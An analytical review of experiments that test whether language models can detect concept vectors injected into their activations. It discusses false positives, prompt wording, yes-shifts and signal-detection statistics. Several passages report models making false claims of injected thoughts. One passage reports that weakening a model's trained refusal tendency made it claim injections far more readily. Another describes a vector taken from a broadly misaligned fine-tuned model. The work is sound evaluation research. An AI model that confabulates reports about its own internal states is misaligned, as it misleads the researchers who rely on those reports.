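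The researchers also trained five models, using about 1,000 pairs of answers in each training run. When the preferred answers affirmed some counterpart to human inner states, most of the models detected more injections, and false positives stayed near zero. When the preferred answers were only emotional in style, expressing surprise and delight, the models also claimed more detections on injection trials, but their false-positive rate rose sharply. If the researchers had run only injection trials, both kinds of training would have seemed to improve introspection.

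### "Trial 30"

Macar and colleagues used the same prompt as Lindsey, except that they varied the trial number from 1 to 10. Their 0% false-positive rate for Gemma applies only to those numbers. They found that some numbers outside that range made the model claim an injection that had not happened. The label "Trial 30" reliably led it to report detecting "apples".

Each conversation contained only one trial, so earlier trials could not have influenced the answer. Perhaps a thirtieth trial suggests a longer story, in which something should have happened by now. That would fit with another finding, that detection rates on injection trials rose slightly with the trial number. But this doesn't explain why the number 30 has this effect, or why the model picks apples.

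Apples were also one of the helpful-only Opus 4's most common false claims, and "apple" was the most common wrong answer from both Qwen and Llama when Lederman and Mahowald had injected something else. For Qwen, it made up 74.8% of wrong names. These models may default to "apple" when they have claimed a thought and have to name it. On an injection trial, a model could give this answer whether it detected something and guessed what it was, or detected nothing.

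The bounds calculated from a count of zero limit the rate of false claims only for repeated runs of the same prompt, so they don't cover an effect like this. Even a million runs of "Trial 1" would not have shown Lindsey what happens on "Trial 30". Suppose a model always makes a false claim on trial 30 and never on trials 1 to 29. Its average rate over the 30 labels is 3.3%, but no single label has that rate, and an experimenter who used only the first ten would report zero.

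A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Even Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of no-injection trials when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The three false claims in *Did I See It or Think It?* also suggest this, since all of them occurred when the model was shown a picture of a concept rather than a plain grey picture.

Researchers could guard against this by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the trial number, greeting and layout, and by running every version of the prompt both with and without an injection. If a label led the model to mention apples, those answers would then appear in both conditions, and comparing the two would reveal the label's effect.

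## Telling a model to expect an injection

If a label like "Trial 30" can make a model report apples, the rest of the prompt could also produce false reports. Before the usual test, the model reads that a researcher can put "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. It could write a convincing report from that description alone.

Telling a model about injections could make it claim injections that never happened, which trials without an injection would reveal. Another possibility is harder to rule out. An injection might disturb the model just enough to stop it from giving its usual answer, "I don't detect an injected thought", and the obvious alternative is "I detect an injected thought". The model would then claim injections only when they happened, but the idea of an injected thought would still come from the prompt.

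### Asking without explaining

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections. The model answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model was aware of it.

If both rates come from 50 answers, yes answers rose from 10 to 21 (p ≈ 0.03), and d′ is about 0.6. About ten of the 21 would probably have occurred anyway, so the injection added about 11, most of which gave no sign that the model had detected an injected concept.

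Opus 4.1 gave no false positives with the usual explanation and made more false claims when it wasn't told about injections. This is the opposite of what would happen if telling a model to expect injections caused more false claims. One reason may be that "anything unusual" is so broad. A model that says yes because it finds being asked about its experiences unusual is not clearly wrong, but a claim to detect an injected thought is false if nothing was injected.

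Lindsey suggests that the explanation "heightens the model's ability to detect concept injection". That may be right, but the two prompts also contain different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the question.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added vectors for pain, sadness or fear to small open-weight models while they worked on a neutral task, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. One wording of the question raised the possibility of an intervention, another used the injected-thought explanation, and a third asked only how the model felt. The answer format stayed the same across wordings, and the options always included pain, sadness and fear.

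The two models without extra training claimed a change on fewer than 1% of no-injection trials under every wording, even when it named the emotions. They hardly ever reported real injections either. Three model versions, three wordings and four strengths gave 36 combinations, and in 35 of them the model never named injected pain. In the remaining combination, Llama-3.1-8B named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of 120 when it could see only the text it had written under the injection.

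That exception occurred with the injected-thought wording at the highest strength. With the same wording and strength, Llama reported a change in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone did not lead it to report one. Telling the model about injections may have helped it slightly, but this was one result among many comparisons. These models almost always answer "nothing", so their low false-positive rate is weak evidence about models that report injections more readily.

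### Seven versions of the prompt

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a broader test on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. The researchers used seven prompts and kept the injection settings the same for each model.

| Prompt | What it tells or asks the model | Hit rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Injections occur on 50% of trials | Moderate in Gemma, higher in Qwen | None |
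| Alternative | If it detects nothing, it can discuss any concept it likes | Moderate in Gemma, higher in Qwen | None |
| Sceptical | Injections occur on 20% of trials, so be conservative | Moderate in Gemma, higher in Qwen | None |
| Anti-reward | Detection earns a reward, but naming any concept brings a penalty | Moderate | None |
| Structured | Answer in the form "Detection: Yes/No" | Much lower in Gemma, but not in Qwen | No rise reported |
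| Hints | Injections feel like "strong associations" or something "on the tip of your tongue" | Lower in both | Higher in both |
| Unprompted | "Notice anything unusual?", with no explanation | Lower in both | Higher in both |

For scale, Gemma's hit rate with the original prompt, at the same layer and strength, was about 38% across 500 concepts.

The hints and unprompted versions are the most informative because hits fell while false positives rose. A greater readiness to say yes would, alone, have raised both rates, so the two prompts must have lowered d′. The unprompted result agrees with Lindsey's finding on Opus 4.1. The hints result is closer to what happens when a doctor suggests a sensation to a patient, since the description of how an injection feels gave the models something to imitate but didn't help them detect one.

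The alternative and anti-reward prompts test whether a model claims a detection only because doing so lets it talk about the injected word. The alternative prompt lets the model mention the word without claiming a detection, and the anti-reward prompt penalises it for mentioning the word at all. Neither prompt eliminated the detections, so a tendency to mention the word doesn't explain them all.

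The sceptical prompt tests the effect of the stated odds. A subject who wants to be right as often as possible should say yes when the evidence favours an intervention by more than the odds against one. If interventions occur on a share p of trials, signal detection theory puts the best criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8, a subject told to expect interventions on half the trials should set its criterion (c) at 0, which gives 82% hits and 18% false positives. If told to expect them on 20% of trials, it should raise c to about 0.8, which gives 55% hits and 5% false positives. The models were told 50% and gave no false positives, so they were far more cautious than those odds justify. Their trained tendency to say "no" seems to affect their answers much more than the stated odds do.

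The false-positive rate was already zero, so the sceptical prompt couldn't reduce it. The models still reported a moderate share of injections after being told that injections were rare.

Macar and colleagues summarise their results as "0% false positives across diverse prompts and dialogue formats". That is too strong, because two of their seven prompts and two of their dialogue formats raised the false-positive rate.

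### When the model plays someone else

The usual prompt gives the model the role of the assistant in a conversation with a user. Macar and colleagues also tried presenting the same dialogue to Gemma as plain text, swapping the roles so that the "user" had to detect injections, and removing the roles altogether. Gemma detected fewer injections in these formats but still gave no false positives.

Gemma also made things up in two other formats, one in which a researcher called Alice tests an AI called Bob, and one in which the prompt asks for a scene where an AI reports its internal state. It would be harsh to call these results false reports about Gemma, since a writer can give a character a feeling without claiming to have it. These formats may also encourage invention, because a scene in which the AI notices nothing would make a dull story.

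Still, the assistant is also a kind of character, one that developers have trained to be cautious when describing its inner life. The absence of false positives in the standard format may partly reflect how that character talks, so the false-positive rate won't necessarily stay low when the same model plays a different role. The character's way of talking doesn't explain why the assistant's answers change when researchers inject something.

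### Supplying the answer in advance

A doctor who asks "Do you feel a tingling in your hand?" suggests what the patient might report. Lederman and Mahowald did something similar with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B by replacing the model's usual "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread."

Without an injection, the word produced no false positives, even though the context made it look as if the model had said "Bread" for no reason. On injection trials, the word made both detection and correct naming more common.

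| Largest increase from supplying the word | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, detection | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, correct naming | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama, detection | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama, correct naming | 8.1% | 17.4% |

These increases come from whichever injection layer showed the largest effect. At every layer, the word improved the models' naming more than their detection. A model that has already reported an injection can just repeat the word to name the concept. Naming the right concept is therefore poor evidence of detection when the word is in the prompt.

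The increase in detection is harder to interpret. The word may have helped the models recognise the injected concept, or the injection may have made them treat an odd word in the conversation as a sign of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald could have separated these explanations by supplying one word and injecting another. If "Bread." also helped models detect an injection of "ocean", the improvement would not depend on recognising the concept.

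### A document about introspection

*Latent Introspection* reports the largest effect of added information. The researchers injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. On some trials, the prompt included a document arguing that language models can introspect.

| Document | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with one | d′ | c |
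|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 | +2.8 |
| Argues that AI introspection is possible | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 | +1.3 |

Each percentage is the average probability that the model's next word is "yes" after "The answer is", not the share of sampled answers that were "yes". An average of 39.9% could mean that the probability is about 40% for every concept, or that it is very high for some of the nine concepts and close to zero for the rest.

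The researchers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but d′ rose too. Rounding can't explain this, because the published figures without the document allow a d′ of at most about 0.3. The model also became more inclined to say yes. On no-injection trials the probability of "yes" rose by only 0.6 points, and it would have risen much more if the model had just repeated what the document told it.

The document tells the model that it may have heard that it can't introspect, "but this is incorrect", explains how information from earlier activations remains available later, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. To separate the effects of information and persuasion, the researchers tried other documents of similar length. One was about balcony gardening, with the same reassuring opening, and another was about introspection in human psychology. They also tried meaningless filler text.

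Accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials, so guessing gives 50%. The document about AI introspection raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, and none of the others raised it above 57%. In this model, neither an encouraging tone nor the topic of introspection was enough to produce the larger gain.

The information given to the model doesn't seem to need to be accurate, although the conference abstract of *Latent Introspection* credits "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". When the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept, the same document brought the model's accuracy to 84%. Accuracy also reached 84% with meaningless filler when they asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". That question is easier because an injected concept could seem salient even if the model had no idea that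 anyone had put it there.

Other results look much more like suggestion. Qwen's probability of answering "yes" without an injection rose to 47% when it was given a poetic document in which what stands out "deserves your trust". With that document, injecting a concept lowered the probability.

The document about AI introspection had a similar effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The model's false-positive rate rose to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so Llama was less likely to claim an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 55% to between 79% and 94% with any document, including the filler and the one about gardening, so the document's topic can't have mattered much.

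The increase to 39.9% is therefore good evidence that Qwen-32B can distinguish injection from no injection better than its usual answers suggest. It does not justify trusting what other models report after they are given the same document. Without no-injection trials, Llama's 73% would look even better than Qwen's 39.9%.

### Did weakening refusal improve detection?

Giving a model a document can overcome its tendency to deny injections, and so can weakening its trained tendency to refuse. Weakening refusal raised Gemma's hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

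With the usual correction for a zero count, d′ can appear to have risen, barely changed or fallen here, depending on the number of no-injection trials.

| No-injection trials behind the 0% | Corrected false-positive rate | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 0.17% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The estimates of d′ before and after are equal if each is based on about 430 trials. Macar and colleagues don't appear to state how many trials they ran for this comparison. The later false positive rate of 7.3% can't come from 100 trials, which would give a whole percentage, but it could come from 22 false positives in 300 trials or 73 in 1,000. If the researchers tested both versions of Gemma equally often, it is wrong to assume 100 trials, and the apparent rise in d′ from 1.3 to 1.8 is also wrong.

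The corrected rate is only a convention, though. Zero false positives in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. At 0.3%, the earlier d′ would be 1.5, so sensitivity may have improved. More trials without false positives could never prove that it did, because each one would make a low earlier d′ less likely.

The criterion clearly fell, from about 2 to 0.55. Even if the true false-positive rate beforehand had been 3%, the criterion would have started at about 1.6. Weakening refusal made Gemma much more prone to report injections, but the published rates aren't enough to show that it became better at detecting them.

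Naming the right concept doesn't show that a model detected the injection either, because the vector pushes the model towards the right word whatever its reason for saying yes. The share of injection trials on which Gemma detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. About 37% of the extra claims named the right concept, compared with 43% of the original ones.

The researchers found similar effects in four other models. An equally large change in a random direction generally produced no gain, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers again relied on hits minus false positives, and ran just ten no-injection trials per setting.

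A separate experiment gives better evidence of improved sensitivity. The researchers trained a small, constant addition to Gemma's activations, using examples that taught the model to report injections and to deny them when there were none. On 100 concepts not used in training, the hit rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and the false-positive rate stayed at zero.

A rise of that size increases z(H) by at least 2.3, whatever the starting point. If the true false-positive rate afterwards was 1%, d′ could have stayed the same only if the earlier rate was about one in 500,000. The bell curves may not be reliable that far into their tails, but a change in criterion alone seems unlikely to explain the rise.

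Whether it helps to make a model readier to report injections can also depend on the prompt. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, researchers encouraged a model to report injected thoughts by adding a direction to its activations. With a prompt that asked about the injected thought first, reports rose from none to 80% of injection trials, and 38.7% of trials met the researchers' standard for clean introspection. The model gave one false alarm on 12 neutral pictures.

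With the researchers' standard prompt, the same direction mainly increased false alarms, to 83%. These included "apple" and "happiness". With an adaptation of Lindsey's introduction, the direction raised yes answers to 39%, but only 2.7% of trials met the standard. In 49% of trials, the model listed the injected concept among the things it had seen in the picture.

### A test with four cells

These experiments change the information models have about injections in general. Researchers could measure expectation about a particular trial by adapting the balanced placebo design and telling the model that an injection has or hasn't happened, regardless of the truth.

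| | Told "A concept has been injected" | Told "Nothing has been injected" |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Qwen-32B: 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | Apparently untested |
| No injection | Qwen-32B: 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document | Apparently untested |

*Latent Introspection* has results for the left-hand column, almost by accident. Its main prompt first says that injections happen on 50% of trials, but then tells the model on every trial that a concept "has been injected" into the message. On trials with no injection, this is false, and Qwen gave "yes" a probability of only 0.2% when it had no document. If Qwen had simply agreed with the researcher, the probability would have been close to 100%. The result would be clearer if the prompt were consistent.

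The usual prompt, which announces a 50% chance of injection, doesn't fit any of the four cells because it doesn't tell the model whether a given trial includes an injection, just as patients in a blinded study aren't told which treatment they receive. A prompt that never mentions injections doesn't fit the right-hand column either, because it doesn't deny that an injection happened.

The most useful missing condition is one in which the researcher injects a concept but tells the model that there was no injection. If the model still reports an injected thought, it contradicts what it was told, so expectation and compliance are poor explanations. This condition is comparable to hidden stimulation in a patient, except that the model still has to be told about injections for the denial to make sense.

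The complete design would show what the announcement changes. If the announcement only makes the model more likely to say yes, hits and false positives will both be higher with it, but d′ will not change. If it helps the model detect the injection, d′ will be higher with the announcement. A model that only repeats what the researcher told it will have a d′ near zero in both conditions.

Five hundred trials per cell would be enough to detect a difference in d′ of about 0.3, if hit rates were around 40% and false-positive rates around 5%. That is far more trials than a patient could tolerate, but they are easy to run on a model, which can complete each of the four cells with no memory of the others. Researchers should also vary the wording, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

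In a third row, the researchers would inject nothing but put something odd in the text, to test the subtler worry about the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used a version of the 50% announcement and asked models to answer "1" for no injection or "2" for an injection. *Latent Introspection* reports their finding that models which seemed to detect injections couldn't reliably tell them from matched changes to the text.

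Those models may have detected something odd and taken the explanation from the prompt, just as someone wearing electrodes might attribute an ordinary itch to the current. If telling a model about injections made it report them as often after odd text as after real injections, a "yes" would be evidence that it had detected something, but not that it had identified the cause.

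## When the injection itself pushes a model towards yes

An injection might make a model answer "yes" without detecting anything, because adding a vector to its activations can change how it answers any question. This differs from mistaking odd text for an injection, where the model has at least detected something unusual.

### The argument

No-injection trials show how a model answers when undisturbed. An injection changes the activations that later layers use to produce an answer, so it may affect the answer to any question. It could make "yes" more likely in general (a yes-shift), or make the model less sure of all its answers, including its usual "no" when asked about injected thoughts. Either way, the model would report injections more often when they had happened, without detecting any of them. A gap in "yes" rates between injection and no-injection trials is therefore not enough to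 show detection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey reasons that a model which says "yes" with an injection and "no" without one must in some way have registered its own state. This inference would fail if the injection itself made the model more likely to say "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a broader form of the same worry, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. In causal bypassing, an intervention causes an accurate report without acting through the internal state the report is about. Morris and Plunkett consider the detection question the strongest existing test against this, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of being injected. However, the vector might still be connected to the word "yes".

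The same thing could happen with brain stimulation. If a pulse of current made a patient agreeable for a few seconds, the patient would say "yes" to "Did you notice anything?" after every real pulse and "no" after every sham. Clinicians could test for this by following a real pulse with a question whose answer is obviously no, such as whether it is snowing in the room. Silent sites, where patients report nothing despite real current, suggest that stimulation doesn't usually make patients more likely to say yes.

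Calculating d′ doesn't solve the problem, because the formula assumes that the subject uses the same threshold, k, on every trial. If an injection lowers the threshold by an amount b, then z(H) = d′ − (k − b), while z(F) is still −k. The difference is d′ + b, so the whole shift towards yes counts as sensitivity. For example, a model that can't detect injections at all and has a false-positive rate of 1% would reach a hit rate of 30% if injections lowered its threshold by 1.8 standard deviations. Its measured d′ would be 1.8, about the same as Opus 4.1's.

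### What each explanation predicts

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. If L is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and we ignore all other words, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A simple yes-shift adds a fixed amount to L. A loss of confidence moves L towards zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical model if an injection added 4 to L or halved it.

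| Question | P(yes) before | After adding 4 | After halving L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Australia larger than Asia?" (L = −12) | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" (L = −4) | 1.8% | 50% | 12% |
| "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" (L = 0) | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| "Is the Earth a planet?" (L = 12) | 99.9994% | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

Both changes make the model more likely to report an injection, but neither noticeably affects its answers to obvious questions. Researchers could ask hundreds of these questions and find no extra "yes" answers. The logits would reveal either change, whereas a question on which the model was evenly divided would reveal only a yes-shift.

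Researchers can also reverse the question and ask, "Was this a trial without an injection?" An injection that pushes the model towards yes would make "yes" more common, while a model that detected the injection should say "no". This doesn't distinguish detection from a loss of confidence, because a model that normally says "yes" to the reversed question would also say "no" more often if it lost confidence.

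### Questions with an obvious answer

Lindsey recognised both alternative explanations. He injected the same concept vectors while asking unrelated questions the model normally answers with "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often. Very strong injections made the answers incoherent, but injections at strength 2, which he used in his main comparison, did not.

This rules out the possibility that the injection makes the model agree with everything. As the table shows, it doesn't rule out a weaker push towards yes that changes the answer about injected thoughts but not firmer answers.

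Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, compared the logits directly. They told Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence. They injected one of ten concept vectors while the model processed that sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. The 4,000 runs covered eight layers and five injection strengths.

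The model appeared to detect 97.3% of the strongest injections at layer 0, the first layer, after the researchers adjusted for its usual preference for "NO". Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then made the same injections while asking factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

| Injection | Change in L, detection question | Change in L, factual questions |
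|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, strongest | +3.19 | +3.22 |
| Layer 0, average over strengths | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| Layer 4, average | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| Layer 8, average | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Layer 20, average | −0.41 | −0.40 |

The injection apparently pushed the model towards "YES" by almost the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about breathing underwater. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of 0.01.

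Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general shift in the output explains all of the apparent detection in this task. That seems right for this model, but the effect is quite different from the one in Claude. Without an injection, L was −3.96 on the detection question, so even the largest average change left it at about −0.8, and the model would still usually have answered "NO". The 97.3% therefore reflects movement towards "YES" more than actual "YES" answers. At layer 20, about as deep in the model as Lindsey's best layer in Opus 4.1, adjusted accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 50.5%, so there was no apparent detection for a yes-shift to explain.

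From layer 8 onwards, injections on average made "YES" slightly less likely for both kinds of question. A loss of confidence doesn't explain this either, because it would have made "YES" more likely in a model that preferred "NO".

The researchers acknowledge that larger models might be able to detect injections even if this one can't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mentions an earlier result from Victor Godet, who found that injections shifted the logits of a larger model, Mistral-22B, by similar amounts on the introspection question and on control questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

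### Twenty questions for two large models

Lederman and Mahowald tried 20 unrelated questions on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For each model, they used the ten concepts it had detected most often. This made the test demanding, because if these vectors had produced "yes" answers only through a general shift towards yes, they should have produced many "yes" answers to the unrelated questions too. Each question had 750 injection trials per model, spread over 15 layers and five strengths.

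Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions without an injection. With an injection, it answered "yes" to 17 of these on at most 2.9% of trials, and on 0.6% on average. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. Qwen names "apple" in most of its wrong guesses about injected thoughts, so the injections may have triggered the same bias towards apples here. Llama's rate of "yes" answers rose notably only for the question of whether snakes have eyelids, where it reached 11.2%.

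Injections made the models less likely to say "yes" to questions they had answered "yes" without one, whereas a general shift towards "yes" should have kept those answers the same. Without an injection, Qwen wrongly said that it could remember previous conversations and that an ordinary household fire could destroy a diamond. With injections, it said "yes" to these questions on only 54.0% and 51.5% of trials, respectively. Llama made the same mistake about diamonds without an injection, but said "yes" on only 30.1% of trials with injections.

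Qwen's figures look more like a loss of confidence, because they end up close to 50%. But the researchers asked each question only once without an injection, so the starting rates are uncertain, and garbled answers may also have lowered the share of "yes".

Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at a middle layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. On the control questions, injections mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its usual level. On the introspection question, the ratio rose far above normal, even in trials where the model finally said "no". The increase was often 10 to 1,000 times according to the paper's main text, but a million times or more according to an appendix.

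The ratios for the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions, whatever the right figure is. A ratio can keep falling even when "yes" is already extremely unlikely, so this comparison avoids the weakness of counting answers to obvious questions. It is good evidence that these models don't have the general shift towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Ambiguous and confusing questions

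*Latent Introspection* used a wider range of questions on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers again stopped the injection before asking the question, then measured how much the injection had raised the probability of "yes".

| Kind of question | Number | Example | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious "no" | 16 | "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" | Under 0.2 points |
| Obvious "yes" | 8 | "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?" | Under 0.2 points |
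| Ambiguous | 6 | "Is a calzone a pizza?" | 8.0 points |
| Confusing, with "no" as the correct answer | 4 | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 points |
| About an injected thought | 1 | "Do you detect an injected thought…?" | 39.1 points |

These results come from the prompt in which the researchers correctly told the model that they injected concepts into its activations. Each row gives the largest change across all the background documents and the condition with no document. The 39.1-point rise occurred with the document containing an argument that AI introspection is possible.

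Questions with an obvious "no" answer add little. With that document, the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% on the introspection question corresponds to adding about 4.4 to L. Adding the same amount on an obvious "no" question would raise the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points if it started below about one in 40,000, which is plausible for a question about penguins. *Latent Introspection* also plots the changes in logits, which are a better basis for this comparison than the probabilities.

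The ambiguous questions are a stronger test. A push of 4.4 would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to about 99%, but on the ambiguous questions it rose by at most 8 points. This is hard to reconcile with a uniform yes-shift if the model was undecided about each question. However, 50% is only the approximate average. If the model was sure that a calzone is a pizza and equally sure that purple is not more red than blue, the average would still be 50%, and a push would hardly move either answer.

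The results on the confusing questions are the hardest to reconcile with interpreting the introspection answers as detection. In several conditions, the injection shifted answers to these questions, such as those about snakes or spiders, more than it shifted answers to the introspection question. A loss of confidence would explain this well, since the model was already uncertain about the confusing questions. But there are only four of them, so one complete change of answer could account for almost all of a 25.8-point rise.

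With the document about AI introspection, the probability of a yes rose by at least 13 points more on the introspection question than on the confusing ones. Loss of confidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise in that condition, although the model's starting probabilities differed between the two kinds of question.

A larger model gives clearer evidence. Losing confidence can raise the probability of "yes" to at most 50%. In one condition, Qwen2.5-72B reached 96.6% accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Even if it never gave a false positive, its probability of "yes" with an injection must have been at least 93%. Something besides lost confidence must have favoured "yes", whether detection or a yes-shift.

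The same controls stopped the researchers from claiming detection in another experiment. They made a vector from the difference in activations between the ordinary Qwen-32B and a version that had become broadly misaligned after further training on a narrow task. Injecting this vector raised "yes" answers by an average of 2.0 points on introspection questions and 16.6 points on ambiguous ones. When the misaligned model itself processed the first part of the conversation, the rises were 0.8 and 11.9 points. Without the ambiguous questions for comparison, the small rises on introspection questions might have been mistaken for weak detection.

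The one exception was a poetic prompt, given without a document, that asked whether anything was "echoing". The vector raised "yes" answers to it by 32.9 points, compared with 0.7 for the controls. The researchers consider these results exploratory, and a large effect in one condition out of many isn't strong evidence.

### Questions that copy the experiment

A model might answer a question about penguins from solid knowledge but be easily swayed on injected thoughts, or on any other strange claim that a researcher says has a 50% chance of being true. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by keeping the experiment's format and changing what they asked about.

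In one version, they told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it could feel hands on 29% of coherent trials. In another version, they told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials, and asked whether he was doing so. Qwen always said "no" without an injection, but with one at the same layer and strength it said "yes" on 16.3% of coherent trials.

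These rates are far above those for ordinary factual questions, so the format matters a lot. But they are lower than the 30% to 60% of trials on which Qwen claimed an injected thought in the comparison with the cow question. Lederman and Mahowald take the remaining difference as evidence of introspection, at least at the layers they tested.

In the case of "I can feel hands", the model might have detected a disturbance and wrongly described it using the prompt's words. That is much less plausible for the cow, because nothing in the model's own state has any bearing on a cow. The 16.3% is therefore the better estimate of how often an injection produces an empty "yes" in this format.

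However, subtracting 16.3 points from the detection rate would be too simple. The cow question is more absurd than the introspection question, so the model probably starts with a firmer "no", and an equal push would produce fewer "yes" answers. A better control would be a question about something equally plausible but unrelated to the model, with a similar probability of a "yes" before injection.

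Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen and Llama a transcript in which a researcher questions an AI, then asked whether that AI had received an injection. They had injected the model reading the transcript, which had no evidence about the other AI. At many layers, the model still said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself, and at some injection strengths it said "yes" more often. They conclude that reports at those layers may reflect a shift towards "yes" that is specific to this kind of prompt.

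At some early layers, the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in the other AI. The researchers first took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states, but lost confidence after further tests. The third-person prompt included a transcript, which made it much longer than the original prompt. When the researchers asked Qwen about itself in equally long prompts, reports at the early layers were also low. The gap seems to have come from the length of the prompt rather than from whom the question was about.

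The researchers also wrote a short third-person prompt that asks "you, Qwen" to detect thoughts injected into a second participant called "Chat". Qwen answered "yes" much more often than with the long version, but the rate was often still significantly lower than for questions about Qwen itself. This gap is better evidence that Qwen has access to its own state, although the prompt may have been confusing because "Chat" speaks in a role that the model has never encountered.

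The problem with length also affects the later experiments. The researchers chose layers and strengths for them where third-person reports were low, and the long prompt may have caused those low rates. The prompts for the questions about hands and the cow are about as short as the original, so their results are stronger evidence that a general tendency to accept strange claims explains some but not all of Qwen's reports.

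### Random vectors and noise

One control is to ask the model unrelated questions while injecting the same concept vector. Another, the matched perturbation, keeps the original question but replaces the concept vector with a random vector of equal size that has no particular meaning. If the random vector produced as many reports as the concept vector, the size of the disturbance would explain them.

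Lindsey found random vectors less effective than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 reported an injection only when the random vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in his main comparison, and then on only 9 of 100 trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection (p ≈ 0.003), so a large enough meaningless disturbance does produce some reports.

In *Latent Introspection*, the researchers drew a new random direction for each concept and repetition and scaled it to the length of the concept vector at every layer. Across 16 prompting conditions, this noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. Noise had a sizeable effect in one condition, where it raised the probability by 10.9 points, but the concept vectors raised it by 45.1 points there.

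The other 15 conditions must have averaged a fall of about 0.5 points. So noise of this size didn't produce even a small general rise in "yes" answers, and an injection's size alone can't explain the model's reports.

The result is much weaker evidence against a yes-shift. Suppose that some direction in the activations makes "yes" more likely, and that concept vectors point partly along it. A random vector would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each token has 4,096 activations, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Noise would therefore have little or no effect on how often the model answers "yes", while concept vectors could still produce "yes" answers without any detection.

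Random vectors may also disrupt a model less than concept vectors do, because later layers have learned to use meaningful directions and may largely ignore the rest. A fairer control would use vectors that disrupt the model as much as the concept vector does, for example ones that make it equally uncertain about unrelated text.

### Is there a single "yes" direction?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether concept vectors work by pointing along one such direction. The researchers divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma3-27B detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. To get the direction, they subtracted the average vector of the second group from that of the first.

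They could then split each concept vector into the part along this direction and the rest, and swap either part with the matching part of a concept vector from the other group. If the direction fully explained the difference in detection between the groups, swapping only that part should make well-detected concepts poorly detected.

| | Unchanged | Part along the direction swapped | Everything else swapped |
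|---|---|---|---|
| Well-detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Poorly detected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along the direction closed a little under half of the gap between the groups, and swapping everything else closed about two fifths. A single direction therefore can't explain all the differences in detection, though it could explain a substantial share. This test alone doesn't show whether that share comes from detection or from a push towards "yes".

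The direction promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous", so the researchers suggest that it represents something like confidence. If injections worked by making Gemma unsure of itself, we might expect the best-detected concepts to point the other way. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a vector that promotes the word "confused" need not make the model confused.

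The researchers also took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. If a fixed direction pushed the model towards "yes", reversing the vector would push it towards "no", so at most one of the two injections could produce detection. Yet both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones. Lindsey similarly found that negated concept vectors worked about as well as the originals on Claude at a suitable strength.

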